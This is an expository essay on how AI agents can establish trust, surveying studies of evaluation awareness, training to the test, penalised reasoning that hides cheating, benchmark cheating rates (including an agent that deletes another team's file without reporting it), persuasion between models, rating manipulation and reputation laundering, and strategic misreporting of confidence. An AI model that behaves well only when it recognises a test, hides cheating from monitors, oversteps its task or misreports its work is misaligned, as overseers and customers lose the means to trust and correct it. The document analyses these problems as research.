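Mittal argues that when claims take no effort to make and are not verified, they turn a network of agents into what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. In Akerlof's 1970 analysis, the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound or a "lemon", but the buyer does not. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and withdraw them, which lowers the average value of the cars still for sale. This can repeat until only the worst cars are left.

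In Mittal's version, reliable providers complete a task correctly with probability *r*<sub>H</sub>, and the rest do so with a lower probability, *r*<sub>L</sub>. Callers give more work or higher fees to providers they believe are reliable. Any provider can publish any advertisement at no cost, and nobody verifies it.

Under these assumptions, callers cannot use advertisements to tell the two types apart. If callers trusted providers with one advertisement more than providers with another, everyone using the less trusted advertisement could switch for free and earn more, so the difference could not last. Callers therefore treat all providers alike and assume each has the average reliability, λ*r*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)*r*<sub>L</sub>, where λ is the share of reliable providers.

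That average then falls. If becoming reliable costs anything, no provider will pay for it, because callers will think the same of the provider either way. Good providers that could earn more elsewhere will leave. Mittal ran a small simulation in which reliable providers were right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Half the providers were reliable at the start, and within a few rounds almost none were. The damage is greater when agents pass work along a chain. If each of five agents in a row is right 55% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the final result is right only about 5% of the time. Mittal chose all these numbers and says the simulation illustrates the proofs and is not evidence about real networks.

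Mittal's argument concerns reliability, and the overclaiming agents in it believe what they say. The argument also applies to safety, where the outcome is somewhat worse. In the running example, a safe agent gives up 2 on every job and can't recover it by making a free claim that unsafe agents also make. Trading can continue in Mittal's market after the good providers leave, because an agent that is right 55% of the time may still be worth a low fee. But a customer who trusts a defecting agent loses 6, so once fewer than 60% of agents are safe, she should hire nobody, and the market closes.

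The most doubtful assumption in Mittal's argument is that making a false claim carries no risk. A large company that falsely advertises safety training risks lawsuits and lost customers, so its claim is some evidence that the training took place. An anonymous operator who can close one listing and open another risks much less. The argument therefore fits an open registry of unfamiliar agents better than a market with a few well-known firms.

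Mittal proposes making false claims expensive. A card might state that an agent summarises a certain kind of contract clause correctly 91% of the time, name the benchmark with its size and date, and say that the figure expires after thirty days. A caller could also set the agent a task whose answer the caller already knows. Ratings and signed statements from outside evaluators would help too, if callers can trust them. Mittal proves that honest and dishonest providers can be told apart once keeping up a false claim costs more than it gains.

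The proof assumes that passing a genuine test is harder for an incapable agent than for a capable one. This is very plausible for skills, because an agent that confuses the parties to a contract will probably confuse them in the test too. It is much less plausible for safety, because a defecting agent can keep records confidential and only has to do so during the test to pass. A test of disposition has to be hard for a mimic for some other reason, most obviously that the mimic cannot tell when it is being tested.

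### A borrowed name

Criminals already copy the names of AI agents. During one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reported that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits were part of a credential-stuffing attack, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these false visits as genuine agent visits that the security vendor Cequence counted across five industries that week.

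All of these figures come from Cequence, which has an interest in showing that the problem is large. They compare impostors on one marketplace with a sample of genuine visits from elsewhere, so they don't measure what share of all agent traffic is false. They do show how easily a program can pose as a known agent, since a visiting program states its own identity. The attackers presumably hoped that a site wanting business from AI shoppers would let a familiar agent through.

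Some genuine agents do not identify themselves. In September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a large telecom company began to receive automated visits that looked like an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks they grew from roughly 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and the monitoring system rated more than 270,000 of their transactions as automated but not malicious. A browser update revealed that the visits were automated, because almost all of this traffic switched to the new version within 48 hours, while the company's human customers took about two weeks.

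A name loses value as evidence when impostors use it, which raises *m* in the earlier formula, and when honest agents hide it, which lowers *s*. Cequence advises ignoring the name and watching what a visitor does, since one that only ever tries to sign in, and always fails, is an attacker whatever it calls itself. This works for password attacks because they happen on the site that is watching. It would not help the customer of a tax agent that sells her records, because the sale would happen where she cannot see it.

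### Friendly conversation

A customer can learn more about an agent by talking to it than by reading its card, but much of what she learns may be unrelated to its disposition. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) investigated what makes one language model trust another. The researchers paired two copies of the same model, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In some trials the two copies first made small talk, sending three messages each. In others, the researchers supplied a ready-made friendly conversation, or told one copy in its instructions that the other was, for example, a long-time collaborator.

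To measure trust, the experiment then had the model answer an 18-item questionnaire about its partner, decide how much of a budget to invest with that partner, and respond to the partner's attempt to change its mind. In the persuasion trials, the partner sent one message arguing against the model's usual answer to a contentious yes-or-no question. For a given model and question, the message was the same whether or not small talk had come first.

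Without small talk, the message changed between 36% and 78% of answers, depending on the model. Buyl and colleagues found that small talk raised the average rate by about 16 to 18 percentage points, although it was unrelated to the question. Humour, compliments and empathy worked about equally well, as did small talk from a partner with no instructions on how to build rapport. When the model's own instructions also described a mentoring relationship, the increase reached 25 points. Small talk had a smaller effect, 5 to 10 points, when the question was which of two politicians had done more good.

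Small talk raised the share of the budget that models invested by 3 to 11 points when $10 was at stake. At $100,000, the effect ranged from a rise of 6 points to a fall of 10, depending on the style of small talk, and DeepSeek in particular became more cautious. The models' questionnaire answers also failed to predict how much they invested. Across the 24 ways of building trust, those that most increased a model's stated trust in its partner tended to increase its investments at $1,000 the least (a rank correlation of −0.54). So a user cannot find out whether a bidder's friendly talk has swayed her agent by asking the agent how much it trusts the bidder.

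The study's comparison trials had no earlier conversation, so part of the effect might come from having any conversation first, friendly or not. A changed answer is also not always a worse one, and newer models may be harder to sway. Even so, the results suggest that a polite defector could gain considerable influence from a few pleasant messages, at least over what another agent believes.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance scams, in which a fraudster builds an online relationship before asking for something. Participants chatted with both a language model and a human operator who followed the same instructions. They trusted the model more, sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and went along with 46% of its requests, a significantly higher rate than for the human. 20 of the 22 participants could tell which partner was the AI, but only after the researchers revealed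 that one of them was. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the study shows that a language model can supply the warmth a scam requires, and a model can do so for thousands of targets at once.

In those experiments the friendly party was, or might have been, untrustworthy. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied AI agents that deserved more trust than they got. Their two experiments involved 675 people in total. In each round, a selector received 10 points and could keep them or invest them with one of two candidates. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned however much of this it had decided to. Before choosing, the selector could ask the candidates a question, which each answered in one sentence. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build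 a personal reputation.

Some of the candidates were GPT-4o bots with no instructions about strategy. In the first experiment, where selectors did not know bots were taking part, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48, so the bots were in principle easy to spot, and a selector who learned to pick the longer reply would have done well.

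Selectors did not learn this. When they invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, not significantly different from chance. They underestimated what bots would return by more than 5 points. Their estimates for humans were accurate at first but rose over time, and by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans, who returned only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors attributed the bots' generosity to humans. Selectors missed the best available option in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in groups without bots.

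The human candidates, who were less generous, benefited without copying the bots. They could see the bots' replies but wrote no more than humans in the all-human groups. They benefited because selectors could not, or did not, tell the humans from the bots. A defecting agent among many safe ones might likewise profit from customers' good experiences with the others. Politeness would help it blend in and would be easy to achieve, since developers train most models to be courteous and a fraudster has no reason to undo that training.

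In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups they labelled each candidate as human or bot. Selectors who saw labels chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but only 42% of the time in the last five. Labels also reduced what selectors lost through poor choices from 3.9 points a round to 2.7. People can evidently learn which kind of partner to trust when they can tell the kinds apart. But the researchers assigned the labels, and every label was true. If candidates had chosen their own, the stingier humans would have had a good reason to call themselves bots, much as the attackers on the marketplace did.

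### When an agent can recognise a test

A test result is harder to fake than a description or a pleasant manner, because the agent has to do something to pass. The main difficulty is that the agent may behave differently in tests than at work. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any information correlated with the test. That information might be unusually tidy formatting or a kind of request that real customers seldom make, and the agent can respond to it without thinking that it is being tested. The dependence can be accidental, as when a model has learned to behave well only on inputs like its training examples, or it can be strategic. An operator could also create the same effect by sending anyone who looks like a tester to a better-behaved model.

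Santos-Grueiro's main theorem is about what an evaluator can infer from test results. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The dispositions an agent might have include some that respond to cues about testing.
3. At least two of these dispositions lead to identical behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour somewhere else.

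The tests therefore cannot be used to distinguish those two dispositions. The evaluator has only a record of what happened in the tested interactions. If two agents choose every action with the same probability in each of those interactions, whatever cues the tests contain, they are equally likely to produce any given record, and no method of scoring it can favour one over the other. A perfect score shows only that an agent complies when tested. Both safe agents and mimics may do this, and repeating the same tests does not help to separate them.

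Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with agents that have to reach a goal on a grid containing lava. Guardrails mark the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. Three agents look equally safe in the tests but behave differently when guardrails are missing. One avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another relies on them and goes wrong without them. A third behaves safely where guardrails are plentiful and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save time.

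The theorem depends mainly on its third assumption, which nearly states its conclusion. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the result as a conditional limit, and accepts that tests can expose specific failures and show how an agent copes with known kinds of pressure. The theorem also does not specify how common the different members of the class are. If few defecting agents could pass, a pass would still be good evidence of safety by Bayes' rule, though not proof.

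A second result in the paper shows that testers can limit how much an agent changes its behaviour between tests and real work by making the cues that distinguish them less informative. If tests and real jobs are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information between the cues and the setting, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose an agent's only cue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested. Then *I* is about 0.005, and the agent's probability of betraying a customer can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points.

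The running example shows roughly how well a tester has to disguise a test. Suppose half of all agents are safe and 95% of those pass. A defecting agent passes whenever it recognises the test, and half the time when it doesn't. A customer can then reasonably trust an agent that passed, provided defecting agents recognise no more than about 27% of tests. Safe agents earn more than defecting ones, and so spread, only if defecting agents recognise less than 14% of tests.

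Even perfectly disguised tests will often miss a rare betrayal. An agent that sells the records of one customer in a hundred has about a 5% chance of selling none in 300 such tests. If it sells the records of one in a thousand, the chance is about 74%. The tester also has to notice the betrayal. For a tax agent, this could mean planting false bank details and waiting, perhaps for months, to see whether anyone tries to use them.

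### Training to the test

An agent can pass a test without recognising it as one if its developer has trained it on similar tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gave the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model tests that included a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

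But training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on cases of this kind, shows the same pattern. It had a blackmail rate near zero in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which did not receive that training.

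The researchers got better results by training Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it gave thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The model matched the best test-like training on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and did better in the audit. In this case a broad improvement took less data than a narrow one, which helps developers who want to build trustworthy models. It does not stop a fraudster from training a model only to pass the test, particularly if the test is public or easy to guess.

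Many models reason in words before they act, so testers can also read what a model writes while it works. Training can easily make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

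The run was small and did not feed into any released model. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Nobody intended to make the model secretive, but it learned to talk about cheating less because such talk was penalised. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A customer cannot know whether the operator of an unfamiliar agent has been as careful.

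### Independent tests still find differences

Outside tests can nevertheless distinguish some models from others. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a design with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

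The 20 models cheated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

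Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder to train a model for this particular test. A model could still notice that it is being tested. Several models have high scores, though, so not every model both recognises the tests and behaves well when it does. High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that cheats in half its runs is not hiding the habit, whereas a low score could come from honesty or from skill at spotting tests.

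The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents such cheating as a warning about settings where more is at stake. That seems a sensible precaution, but good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is not evidence that a model is safe in those settings, because a mimic has every reason to behave well on small tasks and wait for one where betrayal benefits it.

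The scores also apply to models as Gray Swan tested them, but customers deal with agents built on those models. An operator can retrain an open-weight model, or give any model new instructions and tools, and still quote the original model's score.

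## Reputation that can be bought, sold or reset

An agent's reputation shows how it behaved for customers, sometimes over hundreds of jobs, rather than for a tester. If the woman with the tax return could see that one of the two agents had prepared 800 returns without a complaint, she would have better evidence than any badge provides. But a defecting agent can acquire such a record without earning it, or earn it and then exploit the trust it brings.

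### How reputation keeps agents honest

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as a feedback loop. After each job, the customer rates the agent, and a platform adds the rating to the record under the agent's name. Later customers read these records and give more work to agents with good ones. An agent with a bad record loses work or the platform removes it, so its operator has a reason to behave well on the next job. The loop fails if any step fails. For a tax agent, the weak step is the rating, because a customer cannot report the agent for selling her records if she never learns who sold them.

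A customer with one tax return a year has little business to withdraw, so she depends on indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation. Hu and colleagues cite a condition from the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Cooperation of this kind can last only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing someone's reputation, *c* the cost of helping and *b* the benefit of being helped. To see why, suppose everyone helps anyone they don't know to be a cheat. A cooperator gains *b* and loses *c*. A cheat loses nothing but gets help only from those who don't know its reputation, so it gains *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperating is better when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

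In the running example, a trusted agent can earn 5 by defecting and gives up 2 by being safe, so *q* must be above 0.4. That equals the 40% of jobs on which users had to inspect agents to keep mimics from multiplying. The two figures match because knowing an agent's record has the same effect as inspecting it, and one customer's bad experience can warn all the later ones at almost no cost. But this works only if the record is true, and a record can mislead customers in four ways:

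- The ratings are fake, and come from the agent's operator or from accounts the operator controls.
- The ratings are genuine, but the identity they belong to has a new owner.
- The owner is the same, but has changed the model, instructions or tools behind the name.
- The ratings are genuine and the agent is unchanged, but it behaved well only to attract a job worth betraying.

Removing fake ratings does nothing about the other three.

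### Fake ratings on a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

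| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of moving a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

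Most of the 173,473 registered agents seem to be placeholders. The paper's abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the researchers counted agents whose files declared a service. The share with a working service may therefore be lower.

Manipulating a score costs so little because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, a single new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of perfect scores can still raise their averages. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent needed one, and between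 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

Few ratings came with any sign that the reviewer had used the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no payment during the study period in the form used by x402, a payment system for software agents.

Xiong and colleagues traced money to look for Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party runs but presents as independent. A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it. The researchers flagged reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, directly or through other accounts, and linked groups across chains when the same address had funded both.

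On BNB Smart Chain, only 45 accounts, 59.2% of reviewers, wrote 96.3% of the ratings. Twenty accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, roughly three quarters of the chain's total.

The method misses some Sybils. It excludes accounts first funded by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, because the researchers treated such contracts as shared infrastructure. When they examined these accounts separately, they found that one operator on Base had funded 80 of them through a single contract. Each of the 80 gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 did nothing afterwards. A careful fraudster could also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source.

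It may also flag innocent people, since strangers who withdraw money from the same currency exchange could share a first funder. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this activity may be automated clutter not meant to mislead customers. The study also didn't measure whether anyone lost money because of a false score, and little money was at stake. Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could attribute to them, the median agent had received $0.70.

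Even so, a customer could learn almost nothing from a typical score on BNB Smart Chain or Base. The designers of ERC-8004 never meant the plain average to measure trust. They warned about Sybils and expected outside services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that those services did not yet exist. The researchers recommend using medians, limiting the influence of each reviewer and each funder, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Proof of payment may help less than it seems to, because a fraudster can pay their own agent from another account and lose only the fees.

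### An old name on a different agent

Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and there are ordinary reasons to do so. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. But ratings belong to the identity, so a buyer of the token also gets its record. An honest operator leaving the business no longer needs a good record, and a fraudster may pay well for it. The ledger does show the transfer, so a careful customer could ignore earlier ratings.

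An operator who quietly replaces the model behind a listing also keeps the old ratings. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering, and note that it can happen innocently, since companies regularly update the models behind their services without resetting the ratings. They also describe fork laundering, in which someone copies a trusted agent's behaviour by querying it many times, modifies the copy, and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

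Their main argument, which they presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is that language-model agents don't meet the conditions that reputation depends on. They say the rated party must persist over time, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly and remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. The rated party must also be harmed by losing its good reputation and find a new identity hard to get.

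Humans roughly satisfy these conditions because each person has one body, which persists, suffers and cannot be copied. A language-model agent is made of replaceable parts. Its personality depends on its instructions, its operator can erase its memory, and anyone with its files can run another copy. If its instructions include a statement that it has been punished, it may write something contrite, but clearing the conversation erases the lesson. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone has two or more distinct personality states. They conclude that people cannot govern these agents through reputation and should constrain and monitor them directly.

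One reply is that the reputation can belong to the agent's owner or developer. A restaurant can keep its good name after every cook has left, because the owner loses money if the food gets worse. Similarly, an agent's operator can remember complaints, fear losing customers, and replace a model that behaves badly, even if the agent doesn't feel or learn anything. If customers leave, the operator earns less and runs fewer copies. This is how trust was supposed to favour safe agents.

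Hu and colleagues accept that this works today for services with identifiable operators. They answer the objection that corporations have reputations but no bodies by saying that shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. But they expect accountability to weaken as agents delegate to other agents, until the person nominally responsible has little control over what happens. They point to blockchain agents that already control their own money. They are predicting where the market will go, and customers can resist that change by refusing to deal with agents that have no accountable owner.

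The reply therefore seems to refute the claim that reputation cannot work for language-model agents. But it doesn't remove the problems of replaceable parts and easily created names, because an owner may be anonymous and have many accounts. An owner's reputation is also less precise than an agent's, since one company's models can differ as widely as Google's did in Gray Swan's tests.

Hu and colleagues would instead tie an agent's record to its exact configuration, with proof of which model is running, so that any change resets the record. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how finely to define a configuration. If every edit to the instructions reset the record, honest operators would lose theirs whenever they fixed a fault that way.

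### What a record is worth to a defector

If nobody can trace an agent's owner, the owner has little to lose except future income. Suppose that a good record brings in 10 a month, and that the owner values income a month from now at 95% of income today, a discount factor of 0.95. The record is then worth

10 + 9.5 + 9.025 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200

Suppose the owner can open a new identity and regain the same standing after six months without income. Betrayal then costs only the lost income, which is worth 200 × (1 − 0.95⁶), or about 53. Any betrayal that brings in more than 53 is profitable, whereas without a new identity it would have to bring in more than 200. If customers trace only one betrayal in ten to the agent responsible, the expected loss falls to about 5.

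Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). According to Hu and colleagues, the paper shows that when anyone can enter under a new name, no equilibrium does better than one with dues, in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. Hu and colleagues also say it proves that cooperation collapses when names are free. That seems too strong, because dues can sustain cooperation. In the example, deterring a betrayal worth 100 would require dues of about 14 months without income. An honest newcomer would lose as much as a returning fraudster, and some honest newcomers would decide not to enter.

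Software agents can also build a track record within hours. In what Hu and colleagues call speed washing, an agent rapidly completes many small jobs, then exploits its record in one valuable job. If regaining a good record took one month instead of six, betrayal would be profitable whenever it brought in more than 10. A platform could slow this down by giving more weight to ratings from larger jobs or longer periods, but this would again make entry harder for honest newcomers.

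### When a better reputation increases temptation

In the example above, the gain from betrayal doesn't depend on the agent's reputation. In practice, customers entrust more to an agent with a better record, so it has more to steal as well as more to lose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models both effects. An agent's record has a score and a maturity, which is the amount of evidence behind the score, and both bring in business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to make, or steals part of the business entrusted to it and continues with a worse record.

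The balance depends on the fee, the share the agent can steal, and the agent's patience. In most of the paper's numerical examples, the fee is 6% of the business handled in a period, and a betrayal takes 70% of it. Suppose for simplicity that honest work barely changes the record. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent income of 6% per period is worth 120% of one period's business. This is more than the 70% from betrayal, so a better record strengthens the case for honesty. For a less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, the same income is worth only 60%, and a better record makes betrayal more tempting. An agent may still prefer honesty when temptation rises, but a customer cannot assume that the agents with the best records have the strongest reasons to behave well.

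Gatta and colleagues also compare two versions of the model. After a betrayal, the agent either has to start again under a new identity or keeps its old one and receives a bad rating. Starting again is the harsher punishment for an agent with a long record, because one bad rating barely changes that record. Forcing a new start generally reduced the range of records at which betrayal was worthwhile. This is consistent with the problem of cheap pseudonyms. An agent that can easily take a new name loses no more from a betrayal than it would by starting again, but it loses even less under a rating system that hardly reacts to the betrayal.

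The model also includes staking, in which an agent deposits money in proportion to the business it handles and forfeits the deposit if it betrays a customer. A larger stake reduces the gain from betrayal, but it also ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere. If the discount factor is 0.95 and tying up money costs more than 5% of the stake per period, an honest agent loses more over its lifetime by maintaining the stake than it would by forfeiting the same sum once. A larger stake can then make betrayal more tempting for agents that handle a lot of business.

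Larger stakes can tempt some agents more without turning honest agents into defectors. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case where honest work doesn't change the record, raising the stake never makes betrayal the better choice where honesty was better before. For the agents whose temptation rises, honesty was better by a comfortable margin and remains so. The proof assumes that the cost of tying up each unit of money is lower than the fee on each unit of business, and the paper leaves open what happens when stakes are so expensive that they use up the fee. Even when larger stakes work, they lead agents that remain honest to put less effort into their service.

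The model also assumes that every betrayal damages the agent's record and costs it the stake, so the model does not cover undiscovered thefts.

### Behaving well in order to be trusted

An agent can also earn its record honestly and exploit it later. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on eBay, which found that sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site. Some of these sellers were probably exploiting a good reputation they no longer needed. Others may have had failing businesses and sent goods late.

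Lei and colleagues built a simulated marketplace, TruthMarketTwin, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose each product's true quality and the quality they advertised. Buyers learned the true quality after paying, then gave a positive or negative rating. New ratings could take several rounds to appear, so a seller that began to cheat could keep selling on its old record for a while.

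When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers misrepresented their products. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a warrant, a deposit that a buyer could win by showing the claim was false. An earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers had found the same pattern. The sellers, which were trying to make a profit, exploited weaknesses in the ratings on their own initiative. The warrant helped because buyers could check a product's quality after buying it, whereas a tax agent's customer cannot check what happened to her records.

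Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse how an agent might build trust to use later. A user has two tasks in sequence, and can do each herself or pay an agent to attempt it. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, it privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other to the user. She doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and sees how well it performs only if she hands over the task.

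Completely honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. On the final task, a strategic agent that the user still trusts always reports high confidence.

On the first task, though, admitting doubt can benefit the agent later. If the user expects dishonest agents to report high confidence every time, a report of low confidence convinces her that this agent is honest. She does the first task herself, so the agent loses a fee, but she will believe it the next time. A customer might reasonably take an agent's admission of its limits as a sign of good character, but in the model a strategic agent can make the same admission to exploit the trust it creates.

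The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report would come from its incentives and not from misjudging its ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Arghal and colleagues calculated that this pattern of reporting would eliminate 68% of the potential gains from delegation in the two-task game. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user fully understood the agent's strategy, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

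Where the theory predicted that an agent would always exaggerate, the model did so less often, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to hire it and how secure its reputation was. A model with better strategic judgement might therefore be less honest, at least under the same incentives.

### Limiting what a false reputation can take

Even if some false reputations will always get through, a market can limit what they are worth. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. It proposes a payment system without a public score. Each agent trusts particular other agents up to a set amount of money. A payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links connects the payer to the recipient and each link has enough of its limit unused to cover the payment.

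Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a fraudster, and no other honest agent trusts any of the fraudster's accounts. Every payment from an honest agent to those accounts has to use one of these two links. The payments at risk at any moment therefore cannot exceed 20 units, even if the fraudster opens thousands of accounts that all vouch for one another. In tests, Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake accounts, and the amount at risk did not change. Under two simple policies based on public ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts.

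Hu and colleagues cite a theorem that no informative reputation measure can be Sybil-proof if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats all accounts alike. This limit does not apply to AgentValve, which is not symmetric. It starts from a few accounts assumed to be honest, and how far a payer can trust a recipient depends on the payer's own connections.

The system reserves the trust that a payment uses until the customer gives feedback. Good feedback releases that trust and adds a direct link from the customer to the agent, equal to the payment. Bad feedback removes the reserved trust permanently. A new provider can obtain its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that trust, so newcomers can pay their dues in money instead of time.

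These protections make it harder to deal with unfamiliar agents. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on a small network derived from real Ethereum transactions and could route only half of them, even under the most permissive settings. They could route nearly all payments in larger and denser artificial networks, so the problem may ease if the market grows.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the limit also applies to the amount at risk at one moment, not to total losses over time. A defecting agent can do honest work to collect good feedback and so increase the amount it can later take. If a customer does not recognise a fraud before the feedback deadline, the system releases the reserved trust and the fraudster can use it again. And the limit covers only payments. The fee for preparing a tax return may be small, but the bank records the customer hands over could be worth far more to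 a thief.

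## Reading another agent's program or weights

An agent's reputation shows what it has done. Its program might also show what it would do in new situations, including ones where nobody would catch it. This was the appeal of the idea that altruistic AIs could recognise one another from their source code. Game theorists have shown that such recognition can work between short programs that read each other in full. But most AI agents run on neural networks, which are far harder to read.

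### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which people submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action for its owner. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different program while the other owner's stays the same.

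The standard example is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs in which two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. A player does better by 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, so players who cannot see each other's programs both defect and earn 0.

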